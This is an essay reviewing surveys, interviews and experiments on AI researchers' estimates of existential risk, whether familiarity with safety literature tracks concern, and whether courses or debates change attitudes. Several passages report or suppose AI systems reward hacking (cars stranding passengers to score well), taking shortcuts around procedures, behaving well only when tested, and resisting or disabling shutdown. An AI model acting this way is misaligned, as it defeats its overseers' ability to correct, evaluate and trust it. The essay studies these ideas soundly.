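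AI Impacts took several steps to avoid this kind of non-response bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so worried researchers had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished, so few left in irritation when extinction came up. Only 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most persuasively, those who had thought about it little or very little still gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

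These checks make it unlikely that a small group of very worried researchers produced the result, but they can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. Grace knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because they disliked the survey's focus, and Dietterich did so openly. The UCL team had no comparable checks and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer.

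The researchers used public information to compare 369 people who had replied to the AI Impacts survey with 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. Women and highly cited authors were also less likely to take part. UCL's sample leans towards universities too. Both surveys invited only people who had written papers, so neither would have reached practitioners who never publish, such as an engineer who builds products on someone else's model. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts also did not draw on the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have ranked the risks differently.

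### Which researchers worry more

Grace and colleagues compared answers to the extinction questions across three kinds of background.

| Background | Group | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Region of undergraduate study | Asia | 10% |
| | North America | 5% |
| | Europe | 5% |
| Sector | Universities | 5% |
| | Industry | 5% |
| Prior thought about the question | A lot or a great deal | 9% |
| | Little or very little | 5% |

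The differences are small compared with the range of opinion within each group, and they depend on the question. For "extremely bad" effects of human-level AI, the median was 5% in each of these groups that the researchers compared. People who had studied in Asia also gave more weight than others to extremely good effects (15%, against 10% for North America), so they were not simply more pessimistic.

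The paper also reports a much larger gap by prior thought, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. But the same paper reports a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. One of the two figures must be wrong, and it is safer not to rely on the 71%.

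Seniority made little difference to the estimates. Of all respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 55% of those who had started their doctorate by 2003 and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their current field.

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL compared researchers' greatest worries about AI. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). Researchers in companies named hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) more often than those in universities and the public sector, and were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. Almost no company researchers named the environment, compared with 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations. The UCL team reports no difference between sectors on existential risk, which fits the equal medians that AI Impacts found.

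The widest gap was between the roughly half of the sample who believe AGI is inevitable and the quarter who don't. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of believers and 1% of sceptics, while hype was the greatest worry for 2% of believers and 10% of sceptics. This makes sense, since people who doubt AGI will ever exist have little reason to fear it. More surprisingly, believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Teaching students that AGI is coming might therefore lead some to favour slowing AI development, but more to favour speeding it up.

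### Concern without courses

The closest either survey came to a question about education was region of undergraduate study, which is a weak proxy for what people were taught. It also reflects where they grew up, what they read, when they graduated and which jobs were open to them. It would be especially hard to attribute the more worried group's views to its courses, because India is one of the countries where that group might have studied, and Mittal and colleagues found almost no AI ethics in Indian computing courses as late as 2025.

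Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the split by prior thought could be a selection effect, because people who were already worried may have thought about the risk more. "Thought" is also a loose measure, since it could mean a term of reading papers or years of arguing online. A later, smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did test whether people knew the safety literature's main ideas.

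The workplace could still affect researchers' views even though the medians in universities and industry are equal. Companies might attract people who worry less and then expose them to systems that worry them more, and the two effects could cancel out.

The dates of the surveys are more informative than the splits. The 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey had published research by 2022, and university courses on alignment were still rare in early 2024, so hardly any of them can have taken one as a student. Some will have read the risk section in Russell and Norvig's textbook or joined a reading group, and all of them had lived through a year of headlines about ChatGPT. University courses on AI safety are almost certainly not the reason half of them put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

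## Whether knowing the safety literature goes with greater concern

Severin Field asked a more specific question than the AI Impacts survey's one about prior thought: how well did experts know four terms from the safety literature? In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that people who knew the terms tended to worry more. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

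Knowing the safety literature is only weakly linked to greater concern, and a few safety researchers may account for much of that link. If unfamiliarity does explain some scepticism, as Field suggests, that would be a good reason to teach AI safety in core courses.

### 111 experts and eight terms

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, or about 10%. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

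Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, people in industry 16.3%, safety researchers 9.3% and others 8.1%. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111, but they do out of 86 (57, 14, 8 and 7). So about 25 people probably skipped the question about their work, and only eight said they were safety researchers.

Respondents rated their knowledge of each term on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The middle column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the two shares that Field reports.

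| Safety term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The last term, the most obscure, refers to the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

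Field's abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. Field writes that only 21% "had heard of" it, but that figure covers only those who knew a fair amount about it or knew it well. Another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because an unknown part of the remaining 63% had heard the term without knowing more. Field is still right that most of these experts knew little or nothing about a central idea in AI safety.

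Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. The survey also asked about four machine learning terms, and 43% of respondents had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", which means minimising average training loss. Most of them probably do this in their work. 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This claim is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, and more than twice as many respondents agreed with it as knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

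### Tools and agents

Respondents also rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field described two worldviews based on which answers went together. People with the "controllable tool" view think future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. They want AGI sooner and know fewer safety terms. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect future AIs to have self-preservation drives and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

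The table shows the average ratings for the five statements that define the two views.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
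| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field shows that certain opinions correlate, but this doesn't mean that experts fall into two camps. Many respondents held a mixture of the two views. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

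Those two opinions are compatible, partly because whether a respondent calls the risk "overstated" depends on whose estimate they have in mind. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who puts it below 1%. A researcher who puts it at 5% could easily think that Yampolskiy overstates the risk and LeCun understates it.

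### How strong the link is

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. On this scale, 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the figure gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, or from a moderate relationship to almost none. Field writes in the conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but these numbers don't show a strong correlation.

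Field also tested four safety terms against five main beliefs. Chance alone would make about one of those 20 combinations look statistically significant.

Some of the other comparisons look more dramatic but involve small groups. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and 15% of them (about four people) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. In groups this small, a gap of 12 points could easily be chance.

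The safety researchers are a bigger problem. They know the terms because it is their job, and they are far more worried than anyone else in the sample. Even if knowledge and concern were completely unrelated among all the other respondents, adding a few such people would create a correlation. Its size depends on their share of the sample (p), on how far they differ from everyone else in familiarity and belief, and on how spread out the answers are:

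correlation = p(1 − p) × familiarity gap × belief gap ÷ (spread of familiarity × spread of belief)

Safety researchers were about 8% of the sample. They rated the "overstated" statement about 1.7 points lower than the others did, and the spread (standard deviation) of all the ratings was 1.19. Field doesn't give the averages for familiarity, so suppose that safety researchers scored 2 points higher on the five-step scale and that the spread was 1.3. Then:

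0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.16

On these assumptions, eight people would produce about 70% of the reported correlation. If the familiarity gap were 3 points instead of 2, they would produce all of it. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would check this, but the paper doesn't do that.

The scalable oversight result holds up better when safety researchers are excluded. Their average rating for "we can always turn off AIs" was so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all of them knew the term "scalable oversight", removing them would raise the share who agreed among people who knew it from 15% to a little over 20%, still only about half the share among people who didn't. So there may be some real relationship outside the safety field, though this again rests on about four people.

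The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. If unfamiliarity with safety research explains scepticism, a sceptic could also use Field's reasoning to argue that unfamiliarity with machine learning explains concern, but the correlations don't establish either explanation.

### Reading makes people worry, or worried people read

If people who know the safety literature are more concerned, reading it might have made them worry, or worry might have led them to read it. The AI Impacts result on prior thought is open to the same doubt. A third factor might also cause both. For example, researchers who enjoy abstract arguments about future machines may read more of them and find them more convincing than colleagues who think such arguments are a waste of time.

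Statisticians separate these possibilities by asking what the readers would have believed if they had never read anything:

observed difference = teaching effect on those taught + selection effect

The teaching effect is how much the reading changed the people who did it. The selection effect is how much they would have differed from non-readers without the reading. The table gives three invented cases in which readers average 6 and non-readers average 4 on a concern scale from 0 to 10.

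| Invented case | Readers' score if they had not read | Teaching effect | Selection effect | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading does all the work | 4 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mostly worried people read | 5.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 2 |
| Reading reassures people | 7 | −1 | +3 | 2 |

A survey would find the same 2-point difference between readers and non-readers in every case. In the last case, reading makes people less worried, but readers are still more worried than non-readers. The cases differ in the score readers would have had if they had not read the literature. No single survey can measure that score, because those people did read it.

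### Four texts and 87 readers

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Field included a small experiment in the survey. Software assigned each respondent one of four short texts, and respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading it.

- An excerpt from Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, on why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals.
- An excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warns about several technologies.
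- A vivid scenario of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner.
- A *WIRED* news story about a way to block malicious uses of AI. It doesn't mention AGI or existential risk, so it served as the comparison.

Of the 111 people who started the survey, 87 continued past the reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the emotional scenario had about the same effect as the news story. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field interprets the lack of a clear change as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and may get defensive when challenged.

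The experiment was too small to support that interpretation. It divided 87 people among four texts, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference was at least about 0.85 standard deviations. On the "overstated" question, that is a full point out of five, more than half the gap between safety researchers and academics. Few people would expect a five-minute reading to change answers that much.

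Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive because it removes pre-existing differences between people. If the two sets of answers correlated at 0.8, for example, the smallest reliably detectable difference would fall to about 0.53 standard deviations, which is still a large effect for a short excerpt. The loss of the 24 people who left early could also have skewed the result, particularly if the reading annoyed them.

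The written comments show that at least some readers had reasons for rejecting the texts. One said that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph" and compared this to assuming that transistors could shrink forever. This reader understood the argument and objected to a specific step in it, so a longer explanation of the same graph probably wouldn't have persuaded them.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

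In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The invitations offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, but few people replied. Field later used 42 of these interviews to write the nine statements, using a language model to extract the most common objections.

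About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates explained two arguments to them and asked whether each was valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, which is close to instrumental convergence, was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

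Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point. At least 18 must have said both, so these were hardly fixed worldviews. People gave several reasons for rejecting the argument:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work.
- Humans have alignment problems too, and society copes.
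- Companies will test systems before releasing them.
- Nobody would design an objective that caused this problem.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Unfamiliarity with the safety literature could explain some of these objections. A researcher who trusts testing may not have considered that a capable system could behave well during the tests and differently afterwards. One who trusts designers to choose a good objective may not know Russell's argument that nobody can write down everything people care about. The last objection came from seventeen interviewees who said they worried more about misuse than about misaligned AI. But that is a judgement about priorities, and someone could reasonably hold it after reading the whole literature.

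Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, found that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to accept the arguments. Roughly 63% of people who knew the term "alignment" accepted the alignment argument, compared with roughly 53% of those who didn't, a modest difference that could be chance. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the argument had never heard of alignment before, so many researchers evidently needed no background reading to find it plausible.

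Other characteristics predicted sympathy at least as well. Almost everyone who accepted the arguments also thought AGI would arrive at some point, and Gates calls this belief close to a prerequisite for concern. People who accepted both arguments also tended to work at higher-ranked universities (an absolute correlation of 0.37 among 67 academics) and to have more highly cited papers. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these results may be due to chance. The university result could also reflect exposure, if researchers at top departments are more likely to have colleagues who discuss AI risk.

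Five or six months later, Gates contacted 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the hour-long interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and the question didn't cover which way people's beliefs had moved. None of the people who had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview reported doing anything new at work. According to Gates, researchers wanted a concrete technical problem close to what they were already doing.

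### What researchers like to read

Gates also helped run a separate pilot study on reading material, which Field confuses with the interviews. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers most liked a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by the researcher Sam Bowman. They least liked an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a report by Joe Carlsmith, both of which people in effective altruism tend to admire.

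The researchers preferred technical writing by people in their own field. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they wanted more empirical evidence.

These ratings measured how much people liked, agreed with and learned from each text, not whether it changed their minds. When Gates and Burns posted the results, several readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts contain little about existential risk. Researchers may have liked them best because there was less to disagree with. A lecturer who chose readings by popularity alone could leave existential risk out of the course.

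The pilot also suggests how a selection effect could arise. If researchers put down Carlsmith's report after two pages because they dislike speculative arguments, that dislike would explain both why they stay unfamiliar with the literature and why they stay sceptical of it.

### Sceptics who know the arguments

Some people learn the safety literature well and remain unconvinced. Field's survey probably included a few, since 29% of respondents who knew about instrumental convergence still expected AIs to be tools without goals. Published work shows how such people reason more clearly than the survey does.

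An early case is Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), who cite the founding papers on alignment and instrumental convergence in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. Shalev-Shwartz also co-wrote a textbook on machine learning theory. They ask why practitioners aren't scared, and observe that most either don't know about the alignment problem or don't seem to care. One reason they give is that the problem seems to require a kind of machine intelligence whose arrival nobody can predict. Another is that the usual definition of misalignment is too broad to be useful, since it covers any unintended disaster and would therefore include cars' contribution to climate change.

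They propose a narrower definition, under which misalignment is "strategic" if the system changes the world while it is learning in order to increase its reward, and "agnostic" if the harm comes later as a side effect. They then prove that a program that learns from a fixed set of data can't be strategic in this sense. An image classifier, for example, can't learn to manipulate its surroundings because its label for one photo doesn't affect which photo comes next. They called this kind of learning safe, and most machine learning in use at the time worked this way.

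Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use "safe" in a narrow sense. They accept that agnostic harm and deliberate misuse could be catastrophic, but they don't count them as problems specific to AI. They also call training a reinforcement learning agent in the real world categorically unsafe. In one of their examples, a company rewards its self-driving cars for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed. The cars stop, wait for their passengers to get out, lock the doors and drive off down the motorway, where they earn a perfect score.

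For agents trained in a simulator, they offer a test. A person watches a number of simulated runs, and if none looks harmful, the agent is probably safe to that degree. The number of runs needed is:

ln(1/ν) ÷ δ

Here δ is the highest failure rate the tester will accept, and ν is the chance of passing an agent that is worse than that. If δ is 1% and ν is 5%, the tester has to watch about 300 runs. If δ is one in a million, which seems more suitable for a catastrophe, the tester has to watch about three million. The method also assumes that a person can recognise harm on sight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves doubt this, and imagine a chatbot that makes people happier by slowly making them less intelligent.

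The paper's most dangerous scenario was a system that first learns from data and then improves through reinforcement learning after release. Developers now train leading chatbots in two similar stages, although most of the second takes place before release. In 2024 Shalev-Shwartz joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 others in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*. He evidently takes extreme risks seriously even though he rejects the standard definition of alignment.

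Thorstad is a current and more thorough sceptic. He accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. But Thorstad argues that a forecast of catastrophe requires far worse misalignment, and that the standard examples come from very simple systems. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already dated, it refused on moral grounds.

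That refusal is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about its conduct may not match what it does in a task. The models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested sometimes took shortcuts around the official procedure.

Thorstad's reply to the mathematical case for power-seeking is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about agents that choose between situations with more and fewer options. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down or settle in any of four other states, and each of the five states gets a different reward at random. Shutdown has the highest reward only one time in five, so an agent with randomly chosen goals will usually avoid being switched off.

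Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. With 20 such states and the same four alternatives, the best reward is in Dreamland five times out of six. If counting states were a good guide to behaviour, designers could make AI safe by adding Dreamland. But a clever agent might see that all 20 states amount to the same thing. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, so it can't show that agents will resist shutdown.

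Defenders of the power-seeking argument could answer that they never relied on counting alone. Tarsney, who has also formalised the idea, points out that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. People who have read the same papers disagree on these points, and learning safety terminology would not resolve their disagreements.

Other informed sceptics object to picturing AI as an independent agent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite Bostrom's work on superintelligence and reject its tendency to treat AI as something like a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being agents. Their view resembles Field's "controllable tool", but they clearly knew the alternative when they formed it. In *A guide to understanding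 AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another, which would apply to sceptics and worriers alike.

Narayanan's position is also more mixed than the label suggests. In a note on Anthropic's figures about the automation of its own work, he doubts that an intelligence explosion is near and expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every well-specified task. He welcomes this because it keeps people in control. But he warns that this could change if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than computing power. On Field's questionnaire, someone with these views might agree both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

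## Whether teaching and argument change attitudes

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures an AI safety course's effect on students' beliefs by recording their views before and after it and comparing them with similar people who hadn't taken it. The closest evidence comes from surveys of graduates, a public talk and two long debates among forecasters. There are better-designed studies of teaching on other subjects, including the ethics of eating meat.

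### What safety programmes measure

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety work, including BlueDot Impact's courses and the MATS research fellowship. None had published results for a comparison group of any kind, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit prompted ML4Good, a bootcamp outside the 17, to publish its own assessment, which included a response rate but no comparison group.

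Most of these programmes track jobs and publications rather than beliefs. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters points out that it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. Even a precise figure would partly reflect who applied. Jamie Bernardi, a former organiser of BlueDot's courses, argued in 2024 that people sign up because the subject already interests them, so nobody can tell which of their later steps the course caused. At MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and they might well have entered the field anyway.

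In BlueDot's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) says the course's real impact is very difficult to measure and relies on attendance, ratings and projects instead. About 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. Most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main alignment techniques. But participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, which Jones blames partly on a weak session introducing alignment. If a course like this didn't change students' level of concern, it would be hard to tell whether they had rejected the argument or not understood it.

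In 2022, after managing a ten-week summer programme for the Center for AI Safety, Thomas Woodside asked its graduates whether it had changed how important they thought AI safety was. Woodside reports that 44 of the 63 graduates (70%) said it now seemed a more important problem, while one said less important. All 63 answered the anonymous survey because they had to complete it to get the last part of their stipend. Another 41 students had dropped out, and if none of them changed their minds, the share falls to 42% of all 104 students.

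The graduates were also far from typical students. Two thirds had already read a book on AI safety, and 90% had some earlier contact with the field or with effective altruism. Woodside thinks the programme should have included more counterarguments, such as Katja Grace's. Like the course surveys at Harvard and Shibaura, this survey relied on students' own judgement of what they had gained.

Selective programmes could measure their effects better with records they already have. Many score their applicants, so they could compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. Because scores are noisy, the two groups should be much alike, and a later difference between them would probably come from the programme. The method needs plenty of applicants near the cut-off, and a programme like LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people at a time,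 so Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes pool their data.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides the best before-and-after figures, which come from a single evening in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human goals. The audience asked questions at the end.

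About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The table shows changes in their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Only the last row includes the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
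|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Most people kept the same answer, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the shift because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in large jumps.

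Soares and Kestin both ran the event and wrote the study, and they had no comparison group. They gave the second survey minutes after the discussion, when some people may have felt they ought to sound persuaded. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results would make the audience look more persuadable than it was.

The difference between newcomers and experts has another possible explanation. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have decided that they'd known very little before, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade. Still, the pattern is plausible. Gates found tentative evidence that the interviews with AI researchers were more likely to have a lasting effect on people new to AI safety.

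Before the talk, familiarity had no clear relationship with people's risk estimates. Afterwards, less familiar people tended to give higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). In Field's survey of experts, by contrast, people who knew the literature were more concerned. So the link between knowledge and concern can depend on what an audience has just heard, though the short readings in Field's experiment had no clear effect.

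The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi et al., 2024) provides a rare comparison between students who had and hadn't taken an AI class. Around 40% of the 273 undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree (p = 0.005). The syllabus is unlikely to be the cause, because core courses usually cover very little about catastrophe. Students also choose their classes, and those who already thought AI would matter a great deal had more reason to sign up.

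### Six months after a conference

Fodor and Tidmarsh checked whether attitudes had changed six months after an event, and included a comparison group. They surveyed 38 people who went to an effective altruism conference in Melbourne in September 2023 and 40 who didn't, around the time of the conference and again between March and May 2024. One question asked how high a priority AI risk should be within the movement, on a scale from 0 to 4. Fodor and Tidmarsh then compared the changes in the two groups:

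effect = (after − before for attendees) − (after − before for non-attendees)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as a year of alarming news. The researchers found no detectable effect on the priority people gave to AI risk or on any other attitude measured.

Donations were the one apparent exception. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less, so the formula gives an effect of 43 − (−1,263) = A$1,306 per person. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe this result. They had asked about donations in the past six months, and some Australians give once a year, near the end of the tax year in June. They would report a large gift in the first survey and nothing in the second. The non-attendees donated more to begin with and were probably older, so this distorted their figures more, and comparing the two groups didn't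 correct for it.

*Case control survey of EAGx attendees* found no other effect, but this is also weak evidence that there was none. A reader commenting on the study used a tool by Willem Sleegers to estimate that it had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on its answer scales. It would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. About 42% of the people who answered the first survey never answered the second, and many attendees were already so committed to effective altruism that they had little room to change.

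### Forecasters who argued for months

Perhaps an evening or a weekend is too short. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its 169 participants much longer, from June to October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

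In a forecasting tournament where AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about existential risks, hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants (Karger et al., 2023). At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. A lecturer therefore can't cite short-term accuracy as a reason for students to adopt one group's view of extinction over the other's.

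The institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

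Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five points, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried. Argument may explain little of this change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

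### Why the disagreement lasted

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. The participants had spent as long on the subject as many students spend on a whole module, which gives some reason to doubt that a good course would produce agreement.

Different expectations for the years to 2030 also do not explain most of the gap, at least on the questions the participants examined. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

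They also illustrate how little a single good question can do. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to what she believes now:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

So even though she has named something that would greatly reassure her, the likeliest result is that she ends up slightly more worried.

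Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% for the concerned, 90% for the sceptics). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

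The participants also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of a species of eight billion would be extraordinary. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent animals, such as large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated in a real system.

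Students who distrust long chains of reasoning may lose interest during an hour-long derivation of instrumental convergence, but seeing a model disable its own shutdown controls might get their attention. The researchers who took part in Gates and Burns's reading study also asked for more empirical evidence. But demonstrations could also reassure students if the behaviour turns out to be rare.

These 22 people are a poor guide to how a class would react. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed strongly, and they had mostly made up their minds, whereas a student who has never thought about the subject has no position to defend. The sceptics were also more concerned than their estimates suggest, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People whose estimates differ two-hundredfold can still agree that the government should act.

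Both groups also thought they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds in the coming years. If students are similar, a course might affect a student more when she takes it with her whole research group than when she takes it alone, though no one has tested this.

### Ethics modules in computing courses

Computing departments have more experience teaching ethics than teaching about catastrophic risk. One popular method is to embed ethics in technical courses, so that students discuss, say, privacy in the course where they learn to build a database. Harvard began doing this in 2017, and other universities adapted the idea.

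Horton, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*, surveyed University of Toronto students before and after such modules. They reported that the students became more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with ethical questions. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of embedded values analysis modules in Computer Science education*, found similar results at Northeastern University, where students' moral attitudes improved on the measures used and students felt better prepared for the ethical problems they expected to meet at work.

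These results are encouraging, and they are much less subject to selection effects than studies of safety electives, because the students hadn't chosen an ethics course. But interest and confidence are attitudes, which can change independently of knowledge. A student might feel much more confident after a class without knowing any more, or might learn enough to see how hard the questions are and feel less confident.

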